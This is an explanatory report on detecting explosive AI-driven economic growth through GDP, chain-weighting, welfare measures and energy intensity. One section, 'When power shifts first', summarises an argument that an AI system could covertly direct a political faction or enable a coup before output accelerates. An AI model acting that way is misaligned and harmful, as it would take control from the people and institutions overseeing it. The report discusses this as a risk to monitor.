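# Physical and Computational Indicators of Explosive Economic Growth

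## What explosive growth is and how GDP is measured

Explosive growth means that total output grows by about 30% a year or more. The world economy currently grows at about a tenth of that rate. It grew 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The term is used in a debate about whether AI systems able to do most human work would speed up the economy as the Industrial Revolution once did. The standard statistic for answering this question is gross domestic product (GDP). Some details of how GDP is calculated matter a good deal at 30% growth, though they hardly matter at 3%.

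### The 30% threshold

*Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, which is GDP for the whole world. Tom Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that wanted to know how large the effects of AI might be and how soon they might come. The threshold is ten times the world economy's average growth rate since 1900, which is about 3%. It is a convention, and 25% growth would be nearly as unusual. According to Open Philanthropy, Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra defined "transformative AI" by growth of 20–30% a year. Davidson's threshold applies to total output, so one industry growing 300% a year would not necessarily meet it.

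Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tightened the definition by requiring real gross world product to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and it recovered to 95 the next year, that year's 36% growth would not count because output would still be below its old peak. They also stipulate that the figures come from statistical agencies working under conditions at least as good as those in today's richest economies, with new products included and frequent enough sampling.

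Others use the number more loosely. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects several predictions: 30% a year "and beyond" from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, yearly doublings in the 2030s from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, and 10–15% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's figure would not count as explosive growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns Aschenbrenner's figure into a scenario, with world growth of about 2% until the end of 2026, 15% in 2027 and 30% from 2028.

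Researchers who agree on the threshold for explosive growth still disagree about how likely it is. Davidson gave AI-driven explosive growth at least a 10% chance this century, while Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even. Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, later wrote in *AI and explosive growth redux* that explosive growth might occur in a wider range of scenarios than the group had thought.

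### Doubling times

An economy growing at a rate *g* multiplies its output by (1 + *g*) each year, and so by (1 + *g*)^*T* over *T* years. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
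| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

Multiplying the growth rate by ten shortens the doubling time by a little less than a factor of ten, because ln(1 + *g*) rises more slowly than *g*. Ten years at 30% produce as much growth as about 89 years at 3%. Davidson rounds this to a century of progress in a decade, and gives the example of the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

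Growth has accelerated tenfold before, though never so abruptly. Davidson cites estimates that ten thousand years ago world output took around 3,000 years to double, compared with 20 to 30 years since 1900. The estimates for early periods are very uncertain.

Quarterly growth figures can mislead because they are often quoted at an annual rate. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, shows in *Estimating Methods* that growth of 5% in a quarter, compounded over four quarters, becomes 21.6% a year. Growth of only 6.8% in a quarter is equivalent to an annual rate of 30%, and a sharp rebound from a slump could produce that without any lasting change.

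### What GDP counts

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' handbook on the national income and product accounts (the *NIPA Handbook*) defines GDP as the market value of the goods, services and structures that an economy produces in a given period. GDP counts only final products, meaning those that no other producer uses up in making something else. In an example from a Macmillan textbook, a mining company sells ore for $4,200 to a steelmaker, which sells steel for $9,000 to a carmaker, which sells a car for $21,500. Sales total $34,700, but GDP is $21,500 because the price of the car already includes the price of the steel, which includes the price of the ore.

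Statisticians can get the same answer by adding up each producer's value added, which is its sales minus its purchases of intermediate goods and services. The mine adds $4,200, the steelmaker $4,800 and the carmaker $12,500. They can also add up the incomes that production generates, such as wages and profits. All three methods should give the same total, but the results differ somewhat in practice because each method relies on different data.

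GDP counts machines and buildings as final products when a business buys them to use for more than a year. If an economy in a growth explosion put nearly all its output into more factories and computers, its GDP would therefore rise from the start, even if households consumed nothing extra. GDP excludes unpaid housework and care. It also excludes capital gains, so a rise in share prices adds nothing to it directly. Government services have no market price, so the accounts value them at what they cost to produce.

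### From money to quantities

Nominal GDP values output at current prices, so it can double simply because prices have doubled. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. This is easy for a single good. In the Bureau's example, spending on apples rises from $2 to $5 while the price rises from 20 to 25 cents, so the number of apples rises from 10 to 20. Spending increases by 150%, but the real increase is 100%.

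Statisticians calculate most components of real GDP by dividing spending by a price index, known as a deflator, because their sources record dollars rather than units. If spending on some category is $14 and its price index is 112, against 100 in the reference year, the real quantity is $14 / 1.12 = $12.50. An error in the estimated price change therefore becomes an error in the measured growth rate.

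Combining goods raises a further problem because their relative prices also change. Jones (2002), in *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, imagines an economy that makes only computers and oranges, where consumers always spend half their income on each. Computer output grows 10% a year while orange output stays constant, so computers become steadily cheaper relative to oranges.

Suppose statisticians value every year's output at the prices of year 1. Measured growth starts at 5%. But the computers are still counted at their old, high price, so they make up more and more of the total as their output grows. Measured growth rises to 7.2% after ten years and 9.5% after thirty, and continues towards 10%. The oranges eventually make up almost none of measured output, though people still spend half their money on them.

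Chain-weighting avoids this by updating the weights every year and then linking the yearly growth rates together. To a good approximation, real growth is the average of the growth rates of the quantities, with each good weighted by its current share of spending:

real growth ≈ (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 0%) = 5%

and it remains 5% for as long as the spending shares hold. The choice of method has mattered in practice. For 1998, Jones reports US growth of 6.6% with fixed 1992 prices and just under 4% with chain-weighting, which the US accounts adopted in the mid-1990s.

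The weights limit how much one booming sector can raise total growth. If a product accounts for 5% of spending and keeps that share, doubling its output in a year adds less than five percentage points to real GDP growth. For GDP growth to reach 30%, either the output of most of what people buy has to grow fast, or spending has to shift towards products whose output is growing fast.

In chained figures, the real components also do not sum to real GDP. Jones divides American investment in equipment and software by GDP, and the ratio rises from about 6% in 1950 to about 10% in 2000 with nominal figures, but from about 3% to nearly 12% with real ones. Only the nominal ratio shows how much of the economy has gone into building machines, because the real ratio is not a true share and could eventually exceed 100%.

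### Physical indicators

A physical indicator measures something in natural units, such as joules of energy, tonnes of steel, numbers of robots or operations per second. It needs no deflator, but it also has no weights, so there is no sensible way to add joules to robots. A plain count of machines also doesn't reflect differences in their quality.

Physical and computational indicators measure either stocks or flows. A stock is a quantity at a date, such as the robots in service on 31 December, and a flow is a quantity over a period, such as the robots that factories installed during the year. GDP is a flow. A stock and the flow that adds to it can grow at very different rates. If 10% of a stock of 100 machines wears out each year and 20 new ones arrive, the stock grows to 110 and then 119, which is growth of 10% and then 8%, while the flow of new machines does not grow at all. If deliveries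 instead double to 40 in the first year and stay there, the flow grows 100% in that year and the stock grows 30%, followed by 21% in the next. Someone who saw only the first year of either series might mistake a one-time increase in deliveries for explosive growth. For the stock to keep growing at 30%, new machines equal to 40% of it would have to arrive every year, so deliveries would also have to grow at 30%.

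Indicators also measure different stages of production. Electricity and ore are inputs, cars and haircuts are outputs, and steel is one firm's output and another's input. An input tracks output only while each unit of output requires a roughly constant amount of it, and new technology tends to change that amount. Double counting is a problem for physical indicators too. If ore, steel and car production all rise by half, the three increases may reflect a single expansion along one supply chain, and it would be a mistake to treat them as independent evidence.

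Indicators also differ in timing. A leading indicator usually turns before output does, and a coincident indicator turns at about the same time. Orders for chip-making equipment lead the output of chips, which leads the output of whatever people make with them. The electricity that factories draw is closer to coincident. Leading indicators can be less reliable, because firms can cancel orders and leave finished equipment idle. Whether an indicator is leading or coincident depends on what one wants to predict. Data centre construction counts in GDP as the work proceeds, so it coincides with this year's GDP but leads the output of the services that the data centre will run.

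### Why look beyond GDP

The first estimate of American GDP normally comes out about a month after the quarter ends. A government shutdown delayed the first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 from October 30 to December 23, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025). That was twelve weeks after the quarter ended, which is a tolerable wait at 3% annual growth, because the economy expands by only 0.7% in that time. At 30% it would expand by about 6%, as much as it grows in two years at 3%.

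GDP figures are also revised after publication. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) first reported an annual growth rate of −0.3% for the first quarter of 2025, then revised it to −0.2%. A month later, the rate was −0.5%, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Annual updates then typically cover the past five years. These revisions are a fairly weak reason to distrust GDP. The Bureau's September 2025 annual update left average growth for 2019–2024 unchanged at 2.4%, and revisions of a few tenths of a point could not hide a move from 3% to 30%.

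That record comes from an economy that changes slowly, though, and the Bureau's methods depend on slow change. Where data for the first estimate are missing, the Bureau generally fills the gap with previous trends and judgment. It splits shop sales into product lines using proportions from an economic census held every five years. At 30% growth a year, output would be 3.7 times as large after five years, and shops would probably sell many products that did not exist at the last census. Extrapolation from the recent past is least reliable when growth changes pace, so the small revisions of ordinary years are weak evidence of how good the first estimates would be then.

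Some governments may also tamper with their figures. Alan Greenspan, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, said he could not recall informed observers ever questioning the integrity of the American estimates, and that the same was not true of every country's statistics. He named no country, and his remark does not prove that any has tampered, but any faults in national figures carry over into the world total.

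GDP's dependence on prices is a more fundamental problem, because faster publication and honest officials would not remove it. Real GDP is calculated using deflators, which are hardest to construct for products whose quality changes quickly, especially computers. It also weights everything by what buyers currently spend. The economist Anton Korinek, reviewing Davidson's report in *Comments on GWP Growth*, began by asking "growth in what?" and pointed out that GDP is an explicitly human-centred measure of the economy. Physical quantities, such as joules of energy or tonnes of material, do not depend on what anyone pays for them, so they can be used to check a GDP figure. They cannot replace it, because physical quantities and GDP can diverge even when both are measured correctly.

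## Deciding what the indicator should track

Anyone choosing between GDP and physical indicators first has to decide what they want to know. They might want to know how much the economy could produce, how well off people are, who is gaining power, how fast humanity is using up resources, or how fast the world seems to be changing. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) that these may not always move together, so one indicator may not be enough for all five. In particular, he argues that real GDP could grow slowly while technology and living standards took off.

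### When real GDP works

Trammell begins with the formula behind chain-weighting and applies it to consumption. If good *i* takes a share σ*ᵢ* of spending and its quantity grows at a rate *gᵢ*, real consumption grows at

*g* = Σ σ*ᵢ* *gᵢ*

This is a sound guide to how well off people are if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic. "Homothetic" means that someone who prefers one basket of goods to another would still prefer it if the quantities in both were multiplied by the same number. People with such preferences divide a large budget in the same proportions as a small one, so someone who spends 30% of $10,000 on food would also spend 30% of $10 million on it.

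Economists can then describe what people want with a utility function *U*, which gives higher numbers to baskets that people like better, and which doubles when every quantity doubles. Shoppers buy goods until prices are proportional to marginal utilities, meaning the gain in *U* from one more unit of each good. If *xᵢ* is the quantity of good *i* and *Uᵢ* its marginal utility, the good's share of spending works out at *Uᵢxᵢ* / *U*, and so

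*g* = Σ (*Uᵢxᵢ* / *U*) *gᵢ* = growth rate of *U*

Real consumption therefore rises exactly when people get baskets they prefer. Its total change depends only on the baskets at the start and the end, because *U* depends only on the current basket.

Real preferences meet neither condition, because tastes differ and the rich spend a smaller share of their budgets on food than the poor. Trammell considers this a deeper problem than GDP's often-criticized omission of housework, free software and good health. Statisticians could in principle correct those omissions by asking people what they would pay for the missing items. But without common, homothetic preferences, there is no single *U* for the corrected figure to measure.

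### Food and string quartets

Suppose an economy at first produces only food, and the quantity of food grows 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances eventually grows 1% a year. Each good can give people only so much benefit, since there is a limit to the pleasure of eating apples or hearing the same piece again on a given day. Trammell writes the benefit from a quantity *c* of either good as

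*u*(*c*) = *ū* + (*c* + *c̄*)^(1−θ) / (1−θ), with θ > 1

where *ū* is the ceiling and the constant *c̄* makes the benefit zero when *c* is zero. Total utility is the sum of the benefits from food and from music.

The invention makes everyone better off, because they have as much food as before and music as well. But measured growth falls. If θ = 2, spending on each good is roughly proportional to 1/*c* once quantities are large, so spending moves away from the good whose quantity is growing faster. In a year when people spend half their money on each, growth is (0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 1%) = 3%. About 18 years later, the ratio of food to quartets has doubled, food accounts for a third of spending, and growth has fallen to 2.3%. It keeps falling towards 1%.

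Suppose the quartets disappear after fifty years. People again have only food, 11.5 times as much as at the start, which is what they would have had if nobody had ever invented the quartet. In that case, real GDP would also have risen 11.5-fold. But if growth averaged 3% in the years with quartets, real GDP rose only 4.4-fold, and losing the quartets can only lower it further. The two economies end up with identical goods but different real GDPs. Real GDP is therefore path-dependent, meaning that it depends on the route an economy took as well as on where it started and finished.

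In a 2025 interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined two histories of the United States that match atom for atom in 1950 and again in 2025, but in which the inventions in between arrive in a different order. He said that with ordinary preferences, for any GDP growth figure, some order of inventions would produce it, even with perfect measurement, so real GDP is not really a quantity. The interviewer, Anson Ho, replied that physicists call work a quantity, though the work done in moving between two states depends on the path. Ho is right that path-dependence does not make a number meaningless, but comparing the productive capacity of 2040 with that of 2025 requires a number that depends only on the state of the economy in those two years.

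The problem is small over an ordinary year because spending shares hardly change. But at 30% growth, they could change as much in a decade as they have since the 1930s.

### Exploding productivity, constant growth

The quartets are a case of Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending and pull down average productivity growth. Economists often use this to argue that AI will raise growth less than enthusiasts expect, since some tasks will still need people. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) shows that a similar drag on growth could appear even when machines do everything.

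In his example, people consume a single good and GDP grows 2% a year. Full automation then raises productivity growth to 30% a year and makes a second good possible. People already have about as much of the first good as they want, so all the extra capacity goes into the second, and GDP grows 30% a year. After 14 years, the first good accounts for 1/67 of spending. From then on, productivity in the first good doubles every year, while productivity in the second stops growing. GDP growth drops to 100% / 67, or 1.5%, lower than before automation. Without the second good, GDP would be growing 100% a year, but people would be worse off.

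The 2026 essay has a more extreme model, in which productivity explodes for every good. Its goods form an endless series, numbered by *n*, and each can give a person at most one unit of utility. At time *t* the productivity of making good *n* is 1/(*n* − *t*). This rises slowly at first and then without limit as *t* approaches *n*, when the good becomes free.

Let *i* = *n* − *t* be the number of years until a good becomes free. People take unlimited amounts of the goods that are already free and spend their whole budget on goods with less than a year to go, because the rest are still too expensive. They buy −ln *i* units of each, and the budget then gives

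share of spending = −4*i* ln *i*

growth rate of quantity = −1 / (*i* ln *i*)

Each good's growth rate multiplied by its share of spending (a density, because the goods form a continuum) is 4. A good that is a hundredth of a year from becoming free grows at over 2,000% a year, but it accounts for very little spending. Adding up the contributions from *i* = 0 to *i* = 1 gives GDP growth of 400% a year, for ever. The size of that figure depends on the time unit. If *t* counted centuries, the same model would give 4% a year, and every good would still explode in its turn.

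Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open the *Canterbury Tales* in as many browser windows as they like, and readers spend their money on new books. Trammell tentatively guesses that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

The likelihood of such an outcome depends on how fast the new goods grow. Trammell gives two reasons they might grow slowly. More kinds of goods spread researchers more thinly, and producers learn by making things but make few units of a product while it is expensive. But he also points out that semiconductors are fairly new and have grown much faster than most old goods. New goods like that would raise measured growth. In 2025 Trammell wrote that he would be surprised if the effect of new goods alone outweighed the boost from automation.

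### An ocean of orange juice

Fixed base-year prices would keep the weights from shifting, but measured growth would then depend heavily on which year is chosen. Wentworth (2021) illustrates this in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* with an imaginary economy that makes three units each of apples and brass, all priced at $1. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and output of brass rises to 15 units. At the old prices, total output grows from $6 to $18, a factor of 3. At the new prices, it grows from $3.30 to $4.50, a factor of 1.36. The US national accounts now use the geometric mean of these two factors (Whelan 2000, *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*), which is 2.02 in this example.

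John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, concluded that over long periods real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has revolutionised least. He argued that GDP would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, so its smooth history is almost no evidence that AI progress will be smooth. His claim that GDP would look smooth goes too far for chained figures, which he discusses only in a disclaimer. Under chaining, the brass breakthrough doubles measured output in the year it happens, and brass is given less weight in the index afterwards. A jump in AI would show up in a similar way unless the new products became cheap so quickly that they never made up much of people's spending.

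Wentworth suggested using old prices to judge how strange the future will look, since output at 1960 prices shows how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. Trammell disagrees, and gives the example of the oceans turning into orange juice. At supermarket prices from before the change, the juice would be worth more than ten million times the world's annual GDP. But people would gain little beyond free orange juice, so the economy would not have exploded in any sense that matters.

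Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. Whelan calculated American growth in 1998 with various fixed base years:

| Prices used | Growth of US real GDP in 1998 |
| --- | --- |
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Measured at 1970 prices, the United States passed the 30% threshold for explosive growth in 1998. As in Jones's example of computers and oranges, using an old base year values each computer at that year's price, and hardly anyone would have bought so many computers at that price.

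The orange juice example also shows a problem with simple physical totals. A chart of litres of juice produced would show the fastest growth in history while ignoring all other goods, which fixed-price GDP at least includes. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell imagined the Golden Horde, a successor state of the Mongol Empire, consuming nothing but horses. Five horses are better than one, but no number of horses would give its people what a middle-class American has today. Rapid growth in a physical quantity is better evidence of economic growth when the quantity is an input to many different things, as energy is, or when buyers keep paying for more of it. AI systems need the same check, because their output and the spending on them can grow at very different rates.

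### When power shifts first

GDP may also move too late to be a useful indicator for people who care mainly about who will control the future. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the date to worry about is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thinks there is a good chance that it will come years before world output accelerates.

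Advances in AI would cause both events, but the two might require different abilities, and each would come after its own delay. Anyone who expects them to coincide has to explain why the abilities and delays should match. Kokotajlo gives several reasons they might not. Automating much of the economy requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, while a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to direct a political faction from behind the scenes. A coup may need none of the factories, testing and customers that new products need. Rival governments might also keep their best systems off the market, so output would not accelerate even though it could.

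Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying on the analogy, and the output estimates for 1700 are rough, but in this case control over much of the world changed hands before growth accelerated.

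Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had proposed defining a slow AI takeoff as one in which world GDP doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano read the essay and still expected growth to accelerate first. He reasoned that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than past products, so companies could deploy them widely in the months or years before substantially better versions arrive. This is a good answer to the worry about slow deployment, but it doesn't address systems that governments withhold or uses of AI that need only a few copies.

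Kokotajlo allows that the point of no return could come at the same time as the acceleration or years after it. He would rather watch whether small failures give people a chance to learn, how much AI systems differ from one another, how worried people are, how many projects have advanced AI, and how strange and fast-moving the world has become. Few of these have a natural unit of measurement. Computing capacity and electricity use may help track some of them, since even a secret AI programme needs chips and power, but a dangerous system running in an existing data centre might not show up in either.

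### What GDP's defenders can say

GDP has a good record as a guide to living standards. People in countries with high GDP per person nearly always live better than those in countries where it is low. Within a country, boom years are usually better than slumps, and recent decades are better than distant ones. Trammell accepts this but says it does not settle the matter. He imagines a list of goods that people might invent, the first growing 5% a year, the second 5/2%, the third 5/3% and so on. If they invent the first *n* goods, long-run growth approaches (5/*n*)% a year, which is 5% with one good and 1% with five. Each extra invention makes people better off and lowers growth. Yet even in this world, high-GDP countries could afford more of everything available, years with good harvests would be better than years with bad ones, and later decades would be better than earlier ones.

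So the record cannot prove that GDP will rank possible futures correctly, but it is still some evidence. Trammell built his list so that every later good grows more slowly, and he doesn't show that real inventions follow that pattern. Jess Riedel, commenting on the 2025 essay, argued that the past should remain a fair guide, because the odd behaviour in Trammell's example comes from what people want, and AI would not obviously change that more than earlier technology did. Trammell replied that technology capable of automating everything would also change which goods people can make. At 30% growth, the economy would also soon be several orders of magnitude larger than today's, so spending would only have to shift towards a slow-growing good at some point during that growth. That is a reason to be more uncertain about GDP, but it doesn't favour low growth over high.

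Data from the actual economy suggest a moderate gap between GDP and welfare. David Baqaee and Ariel Burstein studied long-run shifts in spending between sectors. They found that when rising incomes or changing tastes cause these shifts, the shifts matter about twice as much for welfare as standard measures of Baumol's cost disease imply. That error is large, but far too small to make GDP unrelated to welfare.

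The other main defence of GDP is based on a model in which robots can make everything, including more robots. If there are *K* robots and each produces the equivalent of *A* robots a year, total output is *AK*. If the economy invests a share *s* of its output in robots, and none wear out, the number of robots and total output both grow at the rate *sA*. With *A* = 2 and *s* = 20%, that is 40% a year without technical progress. Better technology would raise *A*, and the reproduction rates of some animals suggest that *A* could become very high.

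Trammell calls this a powerful argument, but points out that it assumes homothetic preferences. People might turn to new goods made by machines that replicate slowly, or to goods made by machines that replicate even faster. However, his worked examples of slow GDP growth leave out investment, which includes new robots and counts towards GDP. If a quarter of all spending went to robots and their production doubled every year, they would add about 25 percentage points to GDP growth even if consumption didn't grow. Slow-growing consumer goods could keep GDP growth near today's rate only once investment made up a smaller share of spending or robot production grew more slowly.

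Trammell puts even odds on growth peaking above ten times today's rate, roughly the 30% threshold. He gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, unspoilt beaches or the human touch, will permanently limit GDP before its growth has risen more than tenfold. If machines automate everything, the middle half of his estimates for peak growth runs from ten times today's rate to a trillion times. Chained GDP growth of 30% would be good evidence of a real change, because a flood of one cheap product could not sustain it. Growth of 3% would be much weaker evidence that nothing had changed, because something in fixed supply could be limiting GDP.

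### Matching the question to the indicator

A measure of productive capacity would ideally show how many copies of today's total output a future economy could make. Riedel considered dividing future GDP by the future cost of today's basket of goods, but rejected the idea because the result would eventually depend on whichever of today's goods had seen the least improvement in production. Comparing energy, machines and computing capacity side by side is more informative.

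Another useful figure is what Trammell, in the Epoch AI interview, called the network-adjusted capital share. It is the share of a product's price that ends up with owners of capital rather than with workers, counted across the whole supply chain. Suppose a café sells a coffee for $5, of which $1 goes to its staff, $1 to its owners and $3 to suppliers, who then pay their own workers, owners and suppliers. Economists can trace these payments to work out how much of the $5 goes to owners of capital in total. A share close to 100% would suggest that machines could make the product with almost no human labor, which would matter a great deal if the product were drones or computer chips. For American semiconductors, the share is about half and has barely moved. The figure can mislead, because a monopolist's high profits would raise it without any automation.

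For human welfare, Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 for an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the value is $10 million. In theory it equals the utility people expect from the rest of their lives divided by the utility of one more dollar. Interest rates indicate how fast the utility of a dollar is falling, which gives

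growth of lifetime utility = growth of the value of a statistical life + rate of time preference − interest rate

where the rate of time preference is the rate at which people discount the future. From 1940 to 2024 the American figures are 6.0% + 1.0% − 4.7% = 2.3% a year. Lifetime utility rose more than fivefold, compared with roughly a doubling by conventional methods. The formula needs no deflator and allows for new goods, but it is very sensitive to the interest rate. Using a rate 4 percentage points above that on US Treasury bills turns the fivefold gain into a fall of more than half. Even the baseline in the slides by Trammell and Jones has welfare falling 0.5% a year since 1980, which is hard to believe. The method is promising, but it isn't yet reliable enough to detect a change in the pace of progress.

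Resource use is the easiest of the five to match with an indicator. Trammell suggests energy consumption as an index of how quickly humanity is using up its "cosmic endowment", meaning all the resources in the universe that it could ever use. This index counts a joule that heats a swimming pool the same as one that runs a chip factory, which is appropriate for measuring resource use but not welfare. He also tentatively suggests that real GDP may be a fair proxy for how fast the world seems to be changing, if people's attention is roughly proportional to their spending.

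| Question | Suitable indicator | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has total output passed the 30% threshold? | Chain-weighted real GDP, with physical indicators as a check | Late, and dependent on deflators |
| How much could the economy produce? | Energy supply, machines and computing capacity, side by side | No common unit, and some capacity may be idle |
| Could production continue without workers? | Network-adjusted capital share of key products | Monopoly profits also raise it |
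| How well off are people? | The welfare formula of Trammell and Jones | Very sensitive to the interest rate |
| Who is gaining power? | What the best AI systems can do, and who controls them and their computing capacity | Secrecy, and few natural units |
| How fast is humanity spending cosmic resources? | Energy use | Blind to what the energy achieves |
| How fast does the world seem to be changing? | Chain-weighted real GDP growth | Spending is only a rough guide to attention |

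## Reading energy use against economic output

Energy is the broadest physical indicator, because people need it to make or move almost anything. But nobody can infer output from energy use without knowing how much energy each unit of output takes. Economists call this ratio energy intensity, and by definition

energy use = real GDP × energy intensity

If GDP grows at a rate *g* and intensity changes at a rate *i*, energy use grows at

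*e* = (1 + *g*)(1 + *i*) − 1

An economy that grows 3% while its energy intensity falls 2% uses about 1% more energy. The equation is true by definition and explains nothing on its own, but it is useful here because world energy intensity has changed slowly for decades. If that continued, growth of 30% a year would be obvious in the energy figures.

GDP per unit of energy is the inverse of energy intensity and contains the same information. Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2026), in *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution*, prefer this form, which they call the "economic productivity of energy". They argue that it suits a world where energy is scarce because it shows how much a fixed energy budget can produce.

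### The historical record

World energy use has grown sixfold in 75 years while the world economy has grown 14-fold, according to the *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) from the Energy Institute, a professional body. Energy use grew 2.4% a year on average and GDP grew 3.6%. Energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, fell 1.1% a year to about 43% of its starting level.

The American record is similar. In figures cited by Csereklyei, Rubio Varas and Stern (2014) in *Energy and Economic Growth*, energy use per person rose about 1% a year from 1950 to 1998 and energy intensity fell 1.4% a year, so GDP per person must have grown about 2.4% a year. For recent years, the International Energy Agency's (IEA's) *Global Energy Review 2026* gives figures for the world and for China.

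| Place and period | Yearly change in energy intensity |
| --- | --- |
| World, past 75 years | −1.1% |
| United States, 1950–1998 | −1.4% |
| World, 2010–2019 | nearly −2% |
| World, 2019–2024 | −1.3% |
| World, 2025 | nearly −2% |
| China, 2010–2019 | nearly −4% |
| China, 2019–2024 | −0.6% |
| China, 2025 | more than −3% |
| World, 1980 only | −3.3% |

The 1980 figure is the largest single-year change in the Energy Institute's data, which begin in 1965. It resulted from an extreme shock, with crude oil costing ten times as much in 1980 as at the start of the 1970s, after adjusting for inflation. The Energy Institute attributes the fall to big changes in behaviour and to "demand destruction", meaning that some customers stopped buying.

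Energy intensity can also rise. Contucci and colleagues calculate from a study of England and Wales between 1560 and 1900 that a kilowatt-hour of energy supported about $0.21 of GDP before industrialisation, $0.11 in its early phases and $0.13 later. Energy use per dollar of output therefore nearly doubled at first, from 4.8 to 9.1 kilowatt-hours. Italy, which industrialised later, saw no such change over the period. Contucci and colleagues think that factory owners adopted wasteful machines because they were profitable, and that AI may follow the same course. One country is weak evidence for that, and they also report that neither electrification nor microelectronics caused a similar drop in output per kilowatt-hour. They attribute the difference to science, which was ahead of the technology in the later cases. Britain's abundant coal seems at least as good an explanation. If AI did follow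 the British pattern, explosive growth would be easier to detect, because energy use would grow faster than output.

The same researchers find that GDP per unit of energy in advanced economies has risen almost in a straight line for 40 years. The absolute gain has been about the same each year, so the percentage gain has been shrinking. To grow explosively without using much more energy, an economy would need the percentage gain to increase.

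Energy use has decoupled from GDP when the two stop growing together. Decoupling is relative if energy use still grows, but more slowly than GDP, and absolute if energy use falls while GDP rises. Worldwide, decoupling has been only relative. Fossil fuel use closely tracked GDP until 1979, according to the Energy Institute, and over the past decade it grew 1% a year while GDP grew 2.7%. Europe's fossil fuel use fell by 15% over that decade, which is absolute decoupling, but only for fossil fuels and only in one region.

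### What 30% growth would do to energy use

If output grows 30% a year and energy intensity keeps falling 2% a year, energy use grows 27% a year (1.30 × 0.98 − 1) and doubles in just under three years. From today's supply of about 600 exajoules (EJ), that growth would add over 160 EJ in the first year, compared with the 8 to 10 EJ the world added in 2025.

If output grew 30% a year, energy intensity would have to fall by 1 − 1.02/1.30 = 21.5% every year to hold energy growth to 2%. That is more than six times the 1980 record.

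The assumption of a steady 2% fall may be too simple, though. Csereklyei and colleagues studied 99 countries from 1971 to 2010 and found that intensity tended to fall in countries that were getting richer and not in others. If growth itself brings intensity down, faster growth should bring it down faster. The usual way to express this is an elasticity, the percentage by which energy use rises when income rises by 1%. In one of their calculations it was about 0.48 for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 0.40 for the rest. The world's 75-year record implies a higher figure, ln 6 / ln 14 = 0.68. Applying these to 30% growth gives a range of outcomes:

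| Assumption | Yearly change in intensity | Energy growth | Energy doubles in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensity falls at a steady 2% | −2% | 27% | 2.9 years |
| Intensity repeats 1980 every year | −3.3% | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Elasticity of 0.68 (world, 75 years) | −8% | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Elasticity of 0.48 (OECD countries) | −13% | 13% | 5.5 years |
| Elasticity of 0.40 (other countries) | −15% | 11% | 6.6 years |
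| Energy growth held to 2% | −21.5% | 2% | 35 years |

The elasticities come from economies growing at ordinary rates, so applying them to 30% growth is a long extrapolation. But even the lowest implies that energy use would grow 11% a year, about eight times the 2025 rate. For comparison, world oil consumption grew 7.8% a year before the first oil shock in 1973.

Explosive growth can stay nearly invisible in energy data for a while if it all comes from a new sector that uses a tenth as much energy per dollar as the existing economy, which itself stays the same size. In the first year, output would rise from 100 to 130 and energy use from 100 to only 103. This change in the mix of products would lower energy intensity by 21% without any improvement in engineering. If output kept growing 30% a year, the new sector would come to dominate the economy, and energy growth would rise to about 6%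 in the fourth year and 16% in the tenth, eventually approaching 30%.

This scenario is conceivable for software but less plausible for a boom built on new chips, robots and power plants, which take a lot of energy to make. It would also require people to shift nearly a quarter of all spending to the new sector within a year, which should be obvious from company revenues.

### Does energy drive growth or follow it?

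Whether energy intensity could fall by 21.5% a year depends partly on energy's role in the economy. If energy use merely follows output, scarce energy might do little to slow growth. If production depends on energy more directly, an economy that couldn't expand its energy supply wouldn't grow explosively.

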